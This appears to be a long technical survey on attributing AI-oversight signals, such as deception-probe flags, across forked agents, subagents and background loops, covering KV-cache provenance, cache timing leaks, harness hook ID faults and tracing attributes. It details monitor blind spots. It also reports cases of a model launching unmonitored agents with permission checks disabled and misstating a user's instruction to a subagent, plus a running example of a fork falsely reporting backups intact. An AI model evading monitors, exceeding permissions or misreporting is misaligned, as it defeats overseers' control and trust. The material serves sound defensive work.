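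vLLM's own extraction feature keeps hidden states on the GPU. It borrows from speculative decoding, in which a small draft model guesses the next few tokens and the large model checks them. Some draft models take the large model's hidden states as input, so vLLM already had a way to deliver them. Schmitt-Ulms explains that the feature adds a dummy draft model, which predicts nothing and simply writes the hidden states into a KV cache of its own. vLLM manages that cache in the same blocks as the real one, so a prefix hit can recover both. F1's file should then contain all 96,400 rows.

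This takes up GPU memory that could have held other conversations, a drawback that IBM's *vLLM Hook* also notes. Anwar and Keshvadi put Llama-3.1-8B's keys and values at 128 KiB per token. Four layers of hidden states add 32 KiB, so the same memory would hold a fifth fewer tokens. The files also repeat the shared prefix. P, F1, F2, M and every later call would each produce a file of about 3.1 GB. vLLM recommends writing the files to a file system in memory and deleting them soon afterwards, so the monitor has to score them promptly.

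vLLM-Omni now has a cheaper arrangement in ordinary memory. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching in Omni Models* describes a table of hidden states with the same block and slot numbers as the KV cache. In its example, which uses blocks of four tokens, one request begins "The quick brown fox was tired" and a later one begins "The quick brown fox jumped". The server finds the first four tokens in the cache, looks up their hidden states at the same block number, and joins them to the newly computed rows. The table covers only full blocks and only a stage's final hidden states, plus any special outputs for the next stage. A probe trained on a middle layer can't use it.

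Other monitors do not use hidden states for the prefix. *Prefix Probing* (2025) adds short test phrases after the cached prompt and processes only those phrases, so the compute it needs hardly depends on the prompt's length. *Speculative Probing* reads keys and values that a draft model has already computed. Both methods can judge the whole context with little extra compute, but a high score for F1 could come from the inherited text or from its own 400 tokens. An operator would have to run the same test at the fork point to separate the two.

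### Keeping only the scores

A probe's score takes four bytes per token, so the scores for P's whole prefix take 384 KB, about one eight-thousandth of the space needed for the hidden states. Storing less is also better for privacy, because activations derive from what users typed. For that reason, Khatri designed Undercurrent's logs to record a tensor's shape and number type instead of its contents.

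If the monitor combines token scores into one, it also has to carry the calculation across the fork. Because Undercurrent gives each request a new probe, F1's probe starts without P's history. The operator has to hand over the right numbers deliberately:

- For a mean, the sum of the scores and the number of tokens.
- For a maximum, the highest score so far.
- For softmax attention, a running maximum, a normaliser and a weighted sum.

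A softmax attention probe computes two numbers for each token, a relevance a[t] and a value v[t], and gives relevant tokens more weight. The state to save is

m = max a[t], Z = Σ exp(a[t] − m), U = Σ exp(a[t] − m) · v[t],

and the pooled score is U / Z. Subtracting m keeps the exponentials from becoming too large for the computer to represent. To join the prefix (m₁, Z₁, U₁) to F1's tokens (m₂, Z₂, U₂), the monitor takes the larger of m₁ and m₂ as the new m and rescales both parts:

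Z = exp(m₁ − m) · Z₁ + exp(m₂ − m) · Z₂

U = exp(m₁ − m) · U₁ + exp(m₂ − m) · U₂

The result is the same as if the probe had read all 96,400 tokens in one pass, apart from rounding. Some invented numbers show how much the boundary can matter:

| Pooling rule | Saved from the prefix | F1's 400 tokens alone | Whole prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Sum 1,920, count 96,000 | 0.60 | 0.022 |
| Maximum | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
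| Softmax attention | m = 2, Z = 50, U = 5 | 0.80 (m = 6, Z = 3, U = 2.4) | 0.64 |

F1's suspicious tokens barely raise the score if the monitor averages over tokens and includes the prefix, whereas taking the maximum keeps F1's score at 0.97 or higher because of the prefix, whatever F1 does afterwards. Whichever rule detects deception best, an overseer who wants to attribute the alarm needs one score for F1's own tokens and another for the whole prompt.

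The saved state must also come from the exact point of the fork. P keeps working after F1 starts, and the monitor can't remove P's later tokens from a running maximum. Saving every token's score solves this for the mean and the maximum, because the monitor can recalculate either one at any position. Softmax attention requires saving both a[t] and v[t] for each token, which takes 768 KB for P's prefix.

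Saved scores become much less useful when the operator replaces the probe with one that has different weights. Each score preserves one combination of the 4,096 numbers in an activation, which generally isn't enough to calculate another. The scores remain usable if only the threshold changes. If only the constant b changes in a simple linear probe, the operator can undo σ and adjust the result. Adding a new probe's scores to the old probe's running sum would give a number with no clear meaning, so every score needs to be saved with the probe's version.

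An operator can score stored hidden states with a new probe only if they include the layer that the probe reads. Otherwise, the operator has to recompute the prefix from its tokens. A reasonable compromise is to keep scores for every block but hidden states only for flagged blocks. Storing four layers of hidden states takes about half a megabyte per 16-token block. With this compromise, the operator can use a new probe to recheck old flags, but not to find anything the old probe missed.

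## Cache keys that omit provenance

F1 inherits P's activations only if both agents use the same model in the same configuration. An inference engine's own cache checks this. vLLM, for example, hashes each block's tokens together with the identity of any adapter (a small add-on to the model's weights) and a sharing label called a cache salt. But many operators add a second cache for a whole fleet of machines, and it may index its entries by little more than the tokens. A request can then receive keys and values that a different configuration computed. Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) call this provenance-blind reuse in *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving*, because the fleet-wide cache has lost the record of how its entries were computed.

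A cache key is the label under which a server files an entry, whereas attention keys are stored in the entry itself, along with attention values. Song and colleagues call these attention keys and values KV state.

### One collision, step by step

Adapters let an operator specialise one base model for many jobs. *LRAgent* (2026) describes teams of agents that share a base model but use a different adapter for each role. Suppose the engineer's company works this way. P uses adapter A, M uses adapter B for taking notes, and the two run on different machines.

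1. Machine 1 processes P's 96,000 tokens under adapter A. Its local cache files the KV state under hashes that include A's identity.
2. A connector, the software between the engine and the fleet-wide cache, copies the state to the shared store. It computes a new cache key from the tokens and a few facts such as the model's name. The engine never gives it the adapter's identity.
3. M's request arrives at machine 2, which finds no match in its local cache.
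4. The connector on machine 2 computes a cache key from the same tokens. The key matches P's entry.
5. Machine 2 loads the state that A produced and computes only the rest of M's prompt under B. Every new token attends to A's keys and values.

No part of the system reports an error. Without the fleet-wide cache, machine 2 would have recomputed the prompt under B, slowly but correctly.

Song and colleagues read the source code of three vLLM connectors: those for LMCache, vLLM's filesystem store, and the shared store Mooncake. None of them received the adapter, the salt, the version of the weights or their numerical precision. Because different developers wrote the three connectors, Song and colleagues attribute the problem to the general practice of filing entries by content. The evidence for Mooncake comes only from the code, but the other two connectors also produced collisions on running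 servers.

Developers already knew about parts of the problem. LMCache's maintainers closed a request for adapter-aware keys as "not planned", and a guide for one shared store tells operators to change the store's namespace by hand whenever they change weights or adapters. Dynamo's cache-aware router does keep adapters apart by giving each one its own set of block hashes, according to NVIDIA's *LoRA Adapters*.

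### What the wrong state does to the output

In each experiment, one server filled the shared cache under one configuration, and a second server then sent the same tokens under a different configuration. Song and colleagues compared the second server's answers with the shared cache on and off. They tested 12 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, on vLLM and SGLang.

The experiment used pairs of adapters trained to give opposite answers, so that errors would be easy to count. One adapter labelled film reviews normally as positive or negative, and the other swapped the labels. On 100 short reviews, the swapping adapter followed its own rule 94% of the time. This rate fell to 64% when it received the normal adapter's KV state.

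| What differed | Test | Accuracy with the shared cache off | Accuracy with the other configuration's state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter | 100 short reviews | 94% | 64% |
| Adapter | 200 longer reviews | 94.5% | 71.5% |
| Weight version | 300 reviews, 0.5B model | 89.3% | 75.0% |
| Weight version | 300 reviews, 32B model | 95.7% | 94.3% (not significant) |
| Weight precision | 200 reviews, 7B model | 97.0% | 97.0% |
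| Number format of the KV state | Reviews, 0.5B to 14B models | 94.5% to 97.5% | About 47% |

The last row comes from SGLang, where the wrong number format also reduced accuracy on reasoning problems to zero. LMCache already includes the number format in its key.

A further experiment kept the reviews, model and adapters fixed and varied only how much of the prompt's state came from the other adapter. Accuracy was 92% when none of it did and 76% when a quarter of it (33 tokens) did. Accuracy then stayed about the same as that share increased, even when all of the state came from the other adapter. So state from the other adapter causes the errors, and a small amount at the start of a prompt can be enough.

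Adapters with opposite rules are close to a worst case, though. When the instruction-tuned version of a base model received the base model's state, 18 of 20 prompts collided, but accuracy stayed at 94%. Song and colleagues found harm only when the two configurations disagreed about an answer that depended on the cached text. P and M would presumably agree about most of what the engineer said.

### How often it happens

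Production logs don't record the configuration behind each cache entry, so they can't be used to measure the collision rate. Song and colleagues instead constructed two extreme cases with 200 requests each. In the first, they filled the store under one precision and replayed every prompt under another, and 83.5% of requests received state computed under a different precision. In the second, each precision had a machine with a warm local cache, and only 1.5% did.

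Between those bounds, the rate depends heavily on routing. On a four-machine test fleet with 32 system prompts, it was 10% when a load balancer spread requests across machines and almost zero when each conversation stayed on one machine. The risk is greatest when a machine has just started, because its local cache is empty. In a simulated software update, a new machine received state from the old model version on all 100 requests, and its accuracy was 73% instead of 92%.

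A harness that starts many subagents at once may create similar conditions. If the load balancer sends them to machines that haven't seen the conversation, they will all read it from the shared store.

### Salts and timing leaks

Two requests can produce identical KV state that they should not be allowed to share. The first token arrives sooner when a prompt is cached, so one customer can test whether another has recently sent a particular text. Addagada (2026), in *Governing the KV Cache*, measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token for an uncached 2,119-token prefix and 32.8 milliseconds for a cached one. An attacker who knows a form's template can fill in one account number and learn from a single request whether that record is in the cache. Addagada considers agents and coding assistants especially exposed because their shared prefixes are long and often confidential.

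A cache salt closes this leak within one engine. The client sends a string with each request, and vLLM includes it in the hash of the first block. Because the hashes are chained, the salt changes all of them, so only requests with the same salt can share entries.

If the connector drops the salt, the leak returns through the fleet-wide cache. Song and colleagues tested this with a victim using a salt on one machine and an attacker on another machine timing a list of candidate prompts. The attacker identified the victim's prompt every time from lists of up to ten candidates and 93% of the time from a list of a hundred. Heavy load on the store hid the timing difference.

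These results depend on the release. SGLang 0.5.20 kept salts apart in the shared cache, but 0.5.8.post1 did not. The vLLM tests used version 0.9.2, which is now old. LMCache now lets operators set a storage quota for each salt, so its current server must receive the salt. It groups all unsalted requests under one default, so customers who never set a salt are not separated from each other.

### The provenance contract

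Song and colleagues propose a rule for any shared cache. Let x be a sequence of tokens and c a configuration. KV(x, c) is the state that a machine computes for x under c, and Key(x, c) is the cache key. The KV provenance contract requires two things:

- Computational invariant: if KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂), then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).
- Permission invariant: if c₁ and c₂ may not share, then Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂).

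The computational invariant prevents A and B from colliding. The permission invariant covers the use of salts, where the state is the same but sharing is forbidden.

To satisfy both, the repaired software writes the adapter, weight precision, weight version, number format and salt into one descriptor. It hashes the descriptor and adds the result to the connector's usual cache key. This works only if every machine identifies each of these settings the same way. An engine may number its adapters locally, so adapter A could be number 1 on one machine and number 2 on another. Keys based on those numbers would stop the machines from sharing state they could safely share. The keys could also collide again if number 1 meant adapter A on one machine and adapter B on another.

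Identifying an adapter by name can also fail. SGLang 0.5.20 identifies an adapter by its name and file path. When the researchers replaced the weights in that file, the key stayed the same, and SGLang reused the old adapter's cached state for all 5,376 tokens of the prefix. Their fix for SGLang therefore fingerprints the adapter's contents. Their fix for vLLM uses the adapter's name, so it would presumably miss a retrained adapter that kept the old name.

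The descriptor also has to be available at both lookup and storage. In vLLM, the scheduler looks up an entry before the model processes the prompt, and a worker stores the new state afterwards. The scheduler has the request's adapter and salt, but the worker may not. If a developer added them to the key only at lookup, the worker would store entries under keys that the scheduler never looks up, and the cache would stop working for those requests without an error message.

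With the repair in place, no request in the tests received state cached under a different value of any of the five settings, while requests with matching settings still shared cached state. Average latency on a cache hit changed by at most 0.34 milliseconds, within the 3-millisecond variation between runs. The repair has a larger effect on storage, because the cache now keeps a separate copy for each configuration. Twelve prefixes took up 214 MB under one configuration and 856 MB under four. When the copies no longer fitted in a fixed amount of storage, throughput fell from 42 to 15 requests per second.

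Song and colleagues also built a checker that changes one setting at a time and looks for different state under the same key. It can test only the settings that someone has listed. All the tests ran on single hosts with a separate cache server, so the repair has not been tested on a real fleet.

### A correct log with the wrong activations

The paper measured outputs and latency, not probes, so its implications for monitoring are inferred. Suppose the deception probe fires while M is writing its notes. The row map correctly points to M's request, and the log correctly lists adapter B. But B computed the flagged activation while attending to cached state from A, so neither configuration alone would have produced it. An operator who had tested the probe under A and B separately would still not know how it behaves on this mixture.

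Good accuracy wouldn't show that a probe's scores were unaffected. Precision mismatches caused no significant loss of accuracy, but in a separate test they changed 34 of 40 outputs. The activations behind those outputs must also have changed, so the probe's scores may have changed.

The collision also makes the flag hard to investigate. If an overseer replays M's prompt with an empty cache, B computes everything and the flag may disappear. The overseer might then dismiss a real warning as a glitch, or conclude that someone altered the log. Signing the log wouldn't help, because every entry in it is true.

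Stored activations can have the same fault. LMCache's store for hidden states uses the same keys as the KV cache. If those keys omit the adapter, M's monitor will receive A's activations for the first 96,000 tokens and attribute them to B.

A simple precaution is to save with every flag the number of tokens the engine loaded from the shared store. The engines in these tests already counted these tokens. The record should also cover the agent's earlier requests, since an engine may keep loaded state in its local cache and reuse it later under B's label.

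### Which agent wrote the entry

Even a cache that meets the contract doesn't record which agent wrote an entry. P, F1 and F2 have the same adapter, weights and salt, so their shared prefix has the same cache keys whichever of them wrote the entries. vLLM's internal record of a block has no field for the writer. A block can even have two writers, because if a second request generates text that is already in the cache, vLLM may keep both copies until one of the requests ends.

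If a cache entry is sound, its writer makes little difference to a probe's reading, because P and F1 would have computed nearly the same activations. The writer matters when the entry is bad, for example because a machine with outdated weights wrote it. The overseer then needs to find everything else that machine wrote and every agent that read the bad entry.

An operator could make the key identify the writer by giving each agent its own salt, but F1, F2 and M would each have to reprocess the whole conversation. At the Claude Opus prices used earlier, that would cost about $1.44 instead of about 15 cents. On Llama-3.1-8B, each extra copy of the prefix would take up 12.6 GB. *Mirage* (Yan and Zhang, 2026) found that isolating customers' caches raised the median wait for the first token by about 45% on a 14-billion-parameter model at moderate load. The slowdown would probably be larger for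 forks, because they share nearly their whole prompt. Separate salts would let the monitor read F1's whole prompt, but it would also repeat the spy-novel false alarm for each agent.

Addagada proposes adding the salt only where prompts diverge, to reduce the extra computation. In the running example, that is token 96,000, which happens to be the start of a 16-token block. The agents would share the 6,000 blocks before it, and F1's own blocks would carry F1's salt. For a 2,000-token shared prefix and a 119-token private ending, Addagada estimates by extrapolation that this would keep 93% of the benefit of caching. Current engines don't offer the setting. The salt would also add little for forks with different instructions, since their keys differ after the fork anyway, and it would not identify the writer of the shared blocks.

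Two other defences against timing leaks between customers help even less with attribution, because neither records who wrote each cache entry. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) describes an index that marks each entry as private or shareable. Yan and Zhang leave the cache shared and delay replies to suspicious requests, so that a hit takes as long as a miss.

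The writer's name is better kept in a field outside the key, where it can't prevent a match. vLLM can publish an event whenever it stores a block. The format in vLLM's *Kv Events* includes the block's hash, tokens, adapter and salt, but no session or request. A newer version adds the ID of the session that triggered a "store or reuse report", though the documentation warns that this ID does not imply "exclusive ownership" of the block. An operator who kept these events could list a block's readers as well as its writer, which the policy of linking flags to shared segments requires.

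I would use salts to separate customers and this field to separate agents. Errors in the field are harder to detect, because a wrong session ID has no effect on the server, whereas a wrong salt causes a cache miss that somebody may notice. For example, if the harness runs F1 under P's session ID, the events will list both agents' blocks under one session. Events can also arrive twice, so the log has to remove duplicates by sequence number.

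## How agent software labels forks, subagents and background loops

An inference server can record only the names that the harness sends with each request. The harness starts every agent, so it has the information needed to distinguish F1 from P, but it may not send it. The amount of information that reaches a monitor depends on how the harness builds its forks and what it reports while they run.

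### How a harness builds a fork

Qwen's *Fork Subagent Design* describes forks in Qwen Code, a coding agent. When P calls the tool that starts agents without naming a subagent type, the harness copies P's system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of every request), tool definitions, sampling settings and conversation history. It then starts the fork in the background and immediately gives P a placeholder result so that P can keep working.

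The fork's copy of the history also needs placeholders. If P starts F1 and F2 in a single message, both copies end with two tool calls that have no results yet, and a model's interface normally requires a result for every call. Qwen Code inserts the same placeholder text for the missing results in both copies. The copies differ only in the instruction that follows, which tells F1 to write a status report and F2 to free some disk space.

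The interface also requires user and model messages to alternate, so Qwen Code puts the fork's instruction in the same message as the placeholder results, adds an acknowledgement in the model's name, and finishes with a user message that reads only "Begin." A monitor that logs the last message as the agent's task will record "Begin." for both forks. If it also treats every message in the model's name as the model's own writing, it will attribute the harness's acknowledgement to F1. Undercurrent's row map would avoid the second mistake because it labels the acknowledgement's tokens as part of the prompt.

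Claude Code builds forks the same way. According to Anthropic, the model has been able to start them on its own by default since version 2.1.302. A fork has the same tool list as its parent, including tools that won't work in the fork. For example, a fork can't start further forks, but the tool for starting agents stays in its list and returns an error.

### Why the label can't come first

If F1's prompt began with "You are F1" to distinguish it from P, F1 could reuse none of P's cache. Claude Code lets 20 subagents run at once by default. At the Claude Opus prices used earlier, starting 20 forks this way would cost $9.60 instead of about 96 cents.

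Small differences in settings can be just as expensive. Unofficial analyses of Claude Code's leaked source code describe a change that lowered the reasoning effort for a fork but not for its parent. The cache hit rate fell from 92.7% to 61%, and cache writes rose 45-fold. According to the analyses, background forks are now allowed to differ from their parent only in ways that don't break the cache match, such as a permission check that runs on the user's machine.

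According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code has an option that appends an operator's text to the system prompt of every subagent except forks, which reuse the parent conversation's prompt. If an operator used this option to add an identity notice, it would be missing from forks, the subagents that most resemble their parent.

A label can still go after the shared history. Qwen Code puts a fork-boilerplate tag there, and when an agent tries to start a fork, the harness searches the agent's history for the tag and blocks the fork if it finds one. The tag shows that an instance is a fork, but not whether it is F1 or F2. A simple search might also wrongly identify P as a fork if P had opened the source file that defines the tag, because the tag's text would then be in P's history.

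Alternatively, the harness can keep the label out of the prompt, give each instance an ID, and report that ID alongside the agent's actions without affecting the cache.

### Background loops

The unofficial analyses describe several loops that Claude Code runs as forks of the main conversation. Three of them matter most for attribution:

| Loop | What starts it | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt suggestion | The end of a model response | Predicts the user's next message in 2 to 12 words |
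| Memory extraction | The end of a turn, after enough new tokens and tool calls | Saves notes on recent messages to a memory folder |
| Memory consolidation | The end of a turn, if at least 24 hours and five sessions have passed since the last one | Searches past transcripts and tidies the memory files |

In the running example, M is a memory extraction loop that runs only on the main conversation, so it can't read F1's false report until the report has come back to P. If P has already saved something to memory, M skips that stretch of conversation. A note saying that the backups are intact could therefore come from P or M, and the memory file alone may not show which.

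Ordinary subagents leave better evidence because Claude Code saves each one's transcript in a file named after its agent ID. It deletes the file after 30 days by default. Background loops may leave no transcript. The unofficial analyses describe a skipTranscript option, and the code they quote for prompt suggestions turns it on. The analyses are based on one leaked version, so current releases may differ.

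If M runs with this option, a probe on the server can flag M's request, but the harness has no conversation file to match it. The overseer would have to work from the request and the memory file that M edited. M's permissions would also help narrow the search, because in the leaked version the two memory loops can run only read-only commands and can edit files only in the memory folder. If those limits hold, M can't have deleted the backups.

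### The identity fields in Claude Code's hooks

A harness hook is an operator's program that runs at a set moment, such as before each tool call. It is unrelated to the layer hooks that capture activations. According to Anthropic, every Claude Code hook receives session_id, the working directory and the name of the event. When a hook fires inside a subagent, it also receives agent_id and agent_type. The subagent keeps its parent's session_id.

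With invented IDs, the records for the running example might look like this:

| | P | F1 | M |
|---|---|---|---|
| session_id | s71 | s71 | s71 |
| agent_id | Absent | a01 | a03 if the harness treats M as a subagent, otherwise absent |
| Example of a tool call | Start F1 | Write the status report | Edit the memory file |
| Transcript | Main session file | Its own file, named after a01 | Possibly none |

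A monitor that groups events by session_id will merge all of them into one actor. Its log will show that actor deleting the backups, finding the folder gone and then writing that the backups are intact. This looks like a deliberate cover-up, though two agents did these things and F1 was not hiding a deletion of its own. The monitor's response will also be too broad, because stopping session s71 stops P and every other agent in it.

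Grouping by session_id and agent_id together fixes this, but the main agent has no agent_id, so the monitor has to identify P by the field's absence. If a fault drops the field from F2's events, the monitor will attribute F2's actions to P. It will also attribute M's actions to P if the harness runs M's hooks without giving M an ID.

The monitor can also work out which agent started which. According to Anthropic's hook reference, when P starts a background subagent, the tool returns a status of async_launched, the new agent's ID and the prompt it received. The monitor can match that ID to the agent_id in F1's later events. This should also work when subagents start their own subagents, which Claude Code allows to a depth of three by default.

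IDs are safer than names for attributing signals, because a new agent can take a name that an earlier one used. But an ID can cover more than one period of work, since a subagent that resumes after finishing keeps its old ID.

In auto mode, where a classifier reviews tool calls in place of the user, recent versions of Claude Code deliver a subagent's report, such as F1's, through a tool call named SubagentHandback. The subagent's final result then contains only a short note. The sentence about the backups therefore appears in a tool call event from F1, and a monitor that reads only results will miss it. Before P reads the report, Claude Code adds a header that marks it as a subagent's output. It also inserts backslashes into any text that imitates the harness's messages, so the version in P's prompt may differ from F1's original.

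Anthropic's TypeScript library provides the two agent fields for every kind of hook, but the Python library declares them only for tool calls, permission requests, and the start and end of a subagent. A Python monitor that logs when Claude Code replaces a conversation with a summary therefore has no declared field for distinguishing F1's summary from P's.

### Missing, blank and wrong labels

Other harnesses have documented faults that leave a monitor with a label that is missing, blank or wrong:

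| Fault | Product | What the monitor receives | Last reported status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | GitHub Copilot SDK | No hook events for a subagent's tool calls | Fix proposed in May 2026 |
| Missing | Crush | No hook events from subagents | Intended behaviour |
| Missing | Cursor | No stop event for background subagents | Confirmed, with no date for a fix |
| Blank | Cursor | Tool events with empty IDs | Confirmed as unintended, cause not found |
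| Wrong | Cursor | A parent ID that repeats the conversation's own ID | Confirmed, with no date for a fix |

The Copilot SDK is a library for building software on GitHub's Copilot agent. Its hooks ran for the parent's tool calls but not for its subagents', so a rule against deleting files would have stopped P but not F2. A design note, *Subagent Tool Dispatch*, traces such failures to how the SDK tracks sessions. Copilot gives each subagent a child session with its own ID, but the SDK registered only parent sessions. Tool calls, permission requests, hook events and questions for the user could therefore arrive under an ID the SDK had no record of. In the case ductrung-nguyen (2026) describes, a subagent's tool calls failed with an "unknown session" error.

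One repair risks replacing a missing label with a wrong one. In the Java version of the SDK, *Fix onPreToolUse and permission hooks not firing for sub-agent tool calls* (2026) passes an event from an unknown session to another session's handlers. That is the correct session if only one parent session is open, but if several are open, F2's deletion could go to another customer's handler.

*Fix sub-agent hook propagation* (SteveSandersonMS, 2026), a pull request from 14 May 2026, is a more careful repair. It adds a session ID to six kinds of hook event in five programming languages, so an operator can compare an event's ID with the parent's. Its test has a parent start a subagent that opens a file, then checks that hooks fire for both agents and carry different IDs. The repair also needed a separate change to Copilot's runtime and an experimental feature flag. Operators should run the same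 test on their installed version before they rely on its hooks.

A Claude Code subagent shares its parent's session ID, whereas a Copilot subagent has its own. A monitor that groups events by session will therefore merge P and F1 in Claude Code and split them in Copilot.

Crush, a coding agent from Charmbracelet, deliberately prevents subagents from firing hooks. According to a comment in its source code, a hook runs only on the parent's call to start a subagent. The log would show that P started F2, but nothing that F2 did afterwards.

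The Cursor code editor's missing stop events are harder to notice because the start events still arrive. *subagentStop never fires for background subagents*, a bug report on Cursor 3.12.30, compares three small tasks. The foreground subagent produced a stop event after 15 seconds. Neither of the two background subagents did, although one had a transcript showing that it had finished. A monitor would list that subagent as still running long after it had stopped.

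The transcripts are a poor substitute, because the hook's transcript path was empty even though the file existed, and the subagent ID in the hook appeared nowhere in the transcript folder. Across 240 transcripts, 173 of 496 turns had no end marker before the next turn began. Some of those turns were probably interrupted, so a missing marker doesn't show whether the subagent finished.

Cursor mislabels the link between parent and child. *subagentStart hook*, an earlier report on version 3.7.27, found that the start event belongs to the parent's conversation and lists that same conversation as its parent. The subagent then works under a new conversation ID, and its tool events contain no reference to the parent. P, F1 and F2 would appear as three unrelated conversations. Cursor's staff confirmed that an operator can't rebuild the tree from hook data.

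The folder structure might offer a way around this. Cursor stores a subagent's transcript in a folder named after the parent's conversation and names the file after an ID specific to the subagent. If the subagent's tool events use that same ID as their conversation ID, which neither report establishes, the folder name links those events to the parent's conversation.

The labels are blank only intermittently. In *Cursor hooks intermittently emit empty conversation_id / session_id on tool-execution events*, rogue-yuval traced one case. Cursor summarised a long conversation at 21:18:25, in the middle of a turn. From 21:19:01, every tool event had empty conversation, session and model fields, but still included the tool's name and input. The IDs returned with the user's next prompt at 21:23:48. Events that recorded the agent's thoughts had the correct ID throughout. If this happened to F2, the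 log would show which conversation had planned to free disk space but not which one had deleted the backups.

In Cursor's decompiled code, rogue-yuval found that events about thoughts and replies take their IDs from the live conversation, while tool events take theirs from a shared record and use an empty string if the record hasn't been filled in. The reason the record becomes empty is unknown. The fault is strongly correlated with summarising mid-turn, but rogue-yuval captured about 400 tool events in deliberate tests, including repeated summaries, and none had a blank ID. Cursor's staff reproduced only a partial version of the fault.

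A commenter suggested assigning each blank event to the latest conversation in the same workspace. rogue-yuval rejected this because one user may have several sessions active at once. This is normal with forks, since P, F1 and F2 can all be working in the same folder.

A monitor can count blank events and set them aside. It can also detect Cursor's wrong parent IDs by checking whether a conversation is listed as its own parent. An event that the Java fallback sends to the wrong handler is more dangerous because it may look entirely normal.

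### Agents that start other agents by unusual routes

All these labels depend on an agent starting subagents through the harness's tool, which does not always happen. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.001% of completions from the company's internal use, Fable 5.1 created scripts to launch agents with permission checks disabled, although it was itself running in auto mode.

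In the example the card quotes, a user had asked Fable 5.1 to debug some tools. Fable 5.1 tried to start a second copy of Claude Code from the command line, with permission checks off and access to Google Calendar tools. The command also cleared three environment variables, including CLAUDE_CODE_CHILD_SESSION. The name suggests that this variable marks a session as the child of another, so the new agent might have run without that label. Auto mode blocked the command. The card describes such cases as attempts to complete the user's task, and Anthropic found no independent goal behind them.

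If P succeeded in doing this, its hooks would record a shell command with no async_launched status or agent ID, and the new agent would presumably open its own session. A monitor that builds its tree from subagent launches should therefore also search shell commands for attempts to start an agent.

In another case in the card, Fable 5.1 falsely labeled the principal. A subagent had refused to post a code review because only another agent, not the user, had told it to. Fable 5.1 then started a new subagent with a prompt that began "I am", followed by the user's name, and claimed that the user had written the review. The user had typed only "post". Auto mode blocked this command too. A hook would still show which agent had made the attempt, so a monitor should identify an instruction's author from the launch record, never from the instruction's text.

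Anthropic adds that Fable 5.1 may be slightly more likely than Claude Mythos 5 to distort a user's intent when it instructs subagents. Changes to the company's safeguards and subagent instructions could also explain the difference.

### How far the developers' own monitoring reaches

Anthropic's figures come from an automated review of internal traffic after the fact. The company's main pre-release test, in which one model probes another in simulated scenarios, has "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios" and of very long tasks, according to the card. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often forks and subagents misbehave in a job like the engineer's.

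In Claude Code's auto mode, the classifier applies the main conversation's rules to subagents' tool calls and reviews each subagent's work and final report before delivery. But an operator who wants to block F1's report needs a hook that denies the SubagentHandback call. If the hook only requests approval, no prompt appears, and the call goes through even if the classifier flags it.

In its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes misalignment monitoring on "all tool-using inference" in the model's external deployment, similar to its internal system. That should include F1 and F2, which use tools. It is less clear whether it includes a prompt-suggestion loop, which inherits a list of tools but doesn't need to call any. Even if a monitor reads every request from F1 and F2, it can lack a record that P started both.

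Blockchain News reports that an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring covered more than 99.9% of agent traffic but excluded some custom and local setups. Those gaps matter more for attribution than their size suggests if people use such setups to try new ways of running agents. The traffic may also have become harder to read, since OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

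## Carrying agent identity through traces and logs

The harness has the agent IDs and the inference server has the activations, so an overseer needs a way to match the two sets of records. Web services pose a similar problem, because one click can set off work on dozens of machines. Engineers solve it with distributed tracing, which agent developers are now adopting.

### Traces, spans and parents

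A span is the record of one unit of work, such as a database query or a call to a model. According to *Traces*, a guide from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that maintains a common format for such records, a span contains a name, start and end times, its own ID, the ID of its trace and the ID of its parent span. All the spans in one trace share a trace ID. For example, the span for a model call might have the span for the user's prompt as its parent. The prompt's span has no parent, so it is the root. With these IDs, an analyst can rebuild the job as a tree even if the spans come from different machines.

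For this to work, the machines have to pass the IDs along. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a web standard, defines an HTTP header for the purpose:

`traceparent: 00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The 00 is the format version. The long number is the trace ID, the shorter one is the ID of the caller's span, and the final 01 means that the caller may have recorded the trace. A server that receives this header opens a new span with the same trace ID and sets the caller's span as its parent. If it calls another service, it forwards the trace ID but replaces the caller's span ID with its own.

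The header has no field for an agent. That information goes into attributes, the labelled values that a span can carry.

### OpenTelemetry's names for agents

Tools from different developers can combine their spans easily only if they use the same attribute names. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* includes the following:

| Attribute | What it records | Possible value for F1 |
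|---|---|---|
| gen_ai.operation.name | The kind of work | invoke_agent |
| gen_ai.agent.id | The agent's identifier | a01 |
| gen_ai.agent.version | The agent's version | 1.0.0 |
| gen_ai.conversation.id | The session or thread | s71 |
| gen_ai.response.id | One completion from the model | r11 |
| gen_ai.usage.cache_read.input_tokens | Prompt tokens read from the provider's cache | 96,000 |

The definition of gen_ai.agent.id does not specify whether an "agent" is a configuration or a running instance. Its example value begins with "asst_", the prefix OpenAI used for saved assistants, and many conversations could use one saved assistant. A harness that followed this example could give F1 and F2 the same ID.

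The attributes also don't identify the agent that started the current one. An overseer can't reliably infer this from the trace tree because, as Krishnachaitanyakc points out in *Add gen_ai.agent.invocation.trigger attribute to invoke_agent spans*, nesting shows only that one agent ran during another's work, not that the outer agent delegated anything. The proposal, from April 2026, would add an attribute with the value "agent" for delegated work and "direct" for everything else, including scheduled jobs. F1 would get "agent", but P and M would both get "direct", so the attribute wouldn't distinguish the background loop from the main agent.

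All the gen_ai attributes have the status "Development", so they can still change. By December 2026 the project had moved them to a separate repository, according to OpenTelemetry's *Moved*. TrueFoundry, a vendor of AI infrastructure, also describes that repository as still in Development. Version 1.41 already split agent calls into remote and local ones, according to the database company Greptime (2026). OpenTelemetry asks libraries that adopted version 1.36 or earlier to keep emitting the old names by default. One company may therefore collect old and new names at once, so its monitor needs to store the version with each span.

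### What Claude Code exports

Claude Code can export traces, but the feature is in beta and off by default. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, each user prompt opens a root span, and the model requests and tool calls that follow become its children. When P calls the tool that starts F1, F1's spans go under that tool call.

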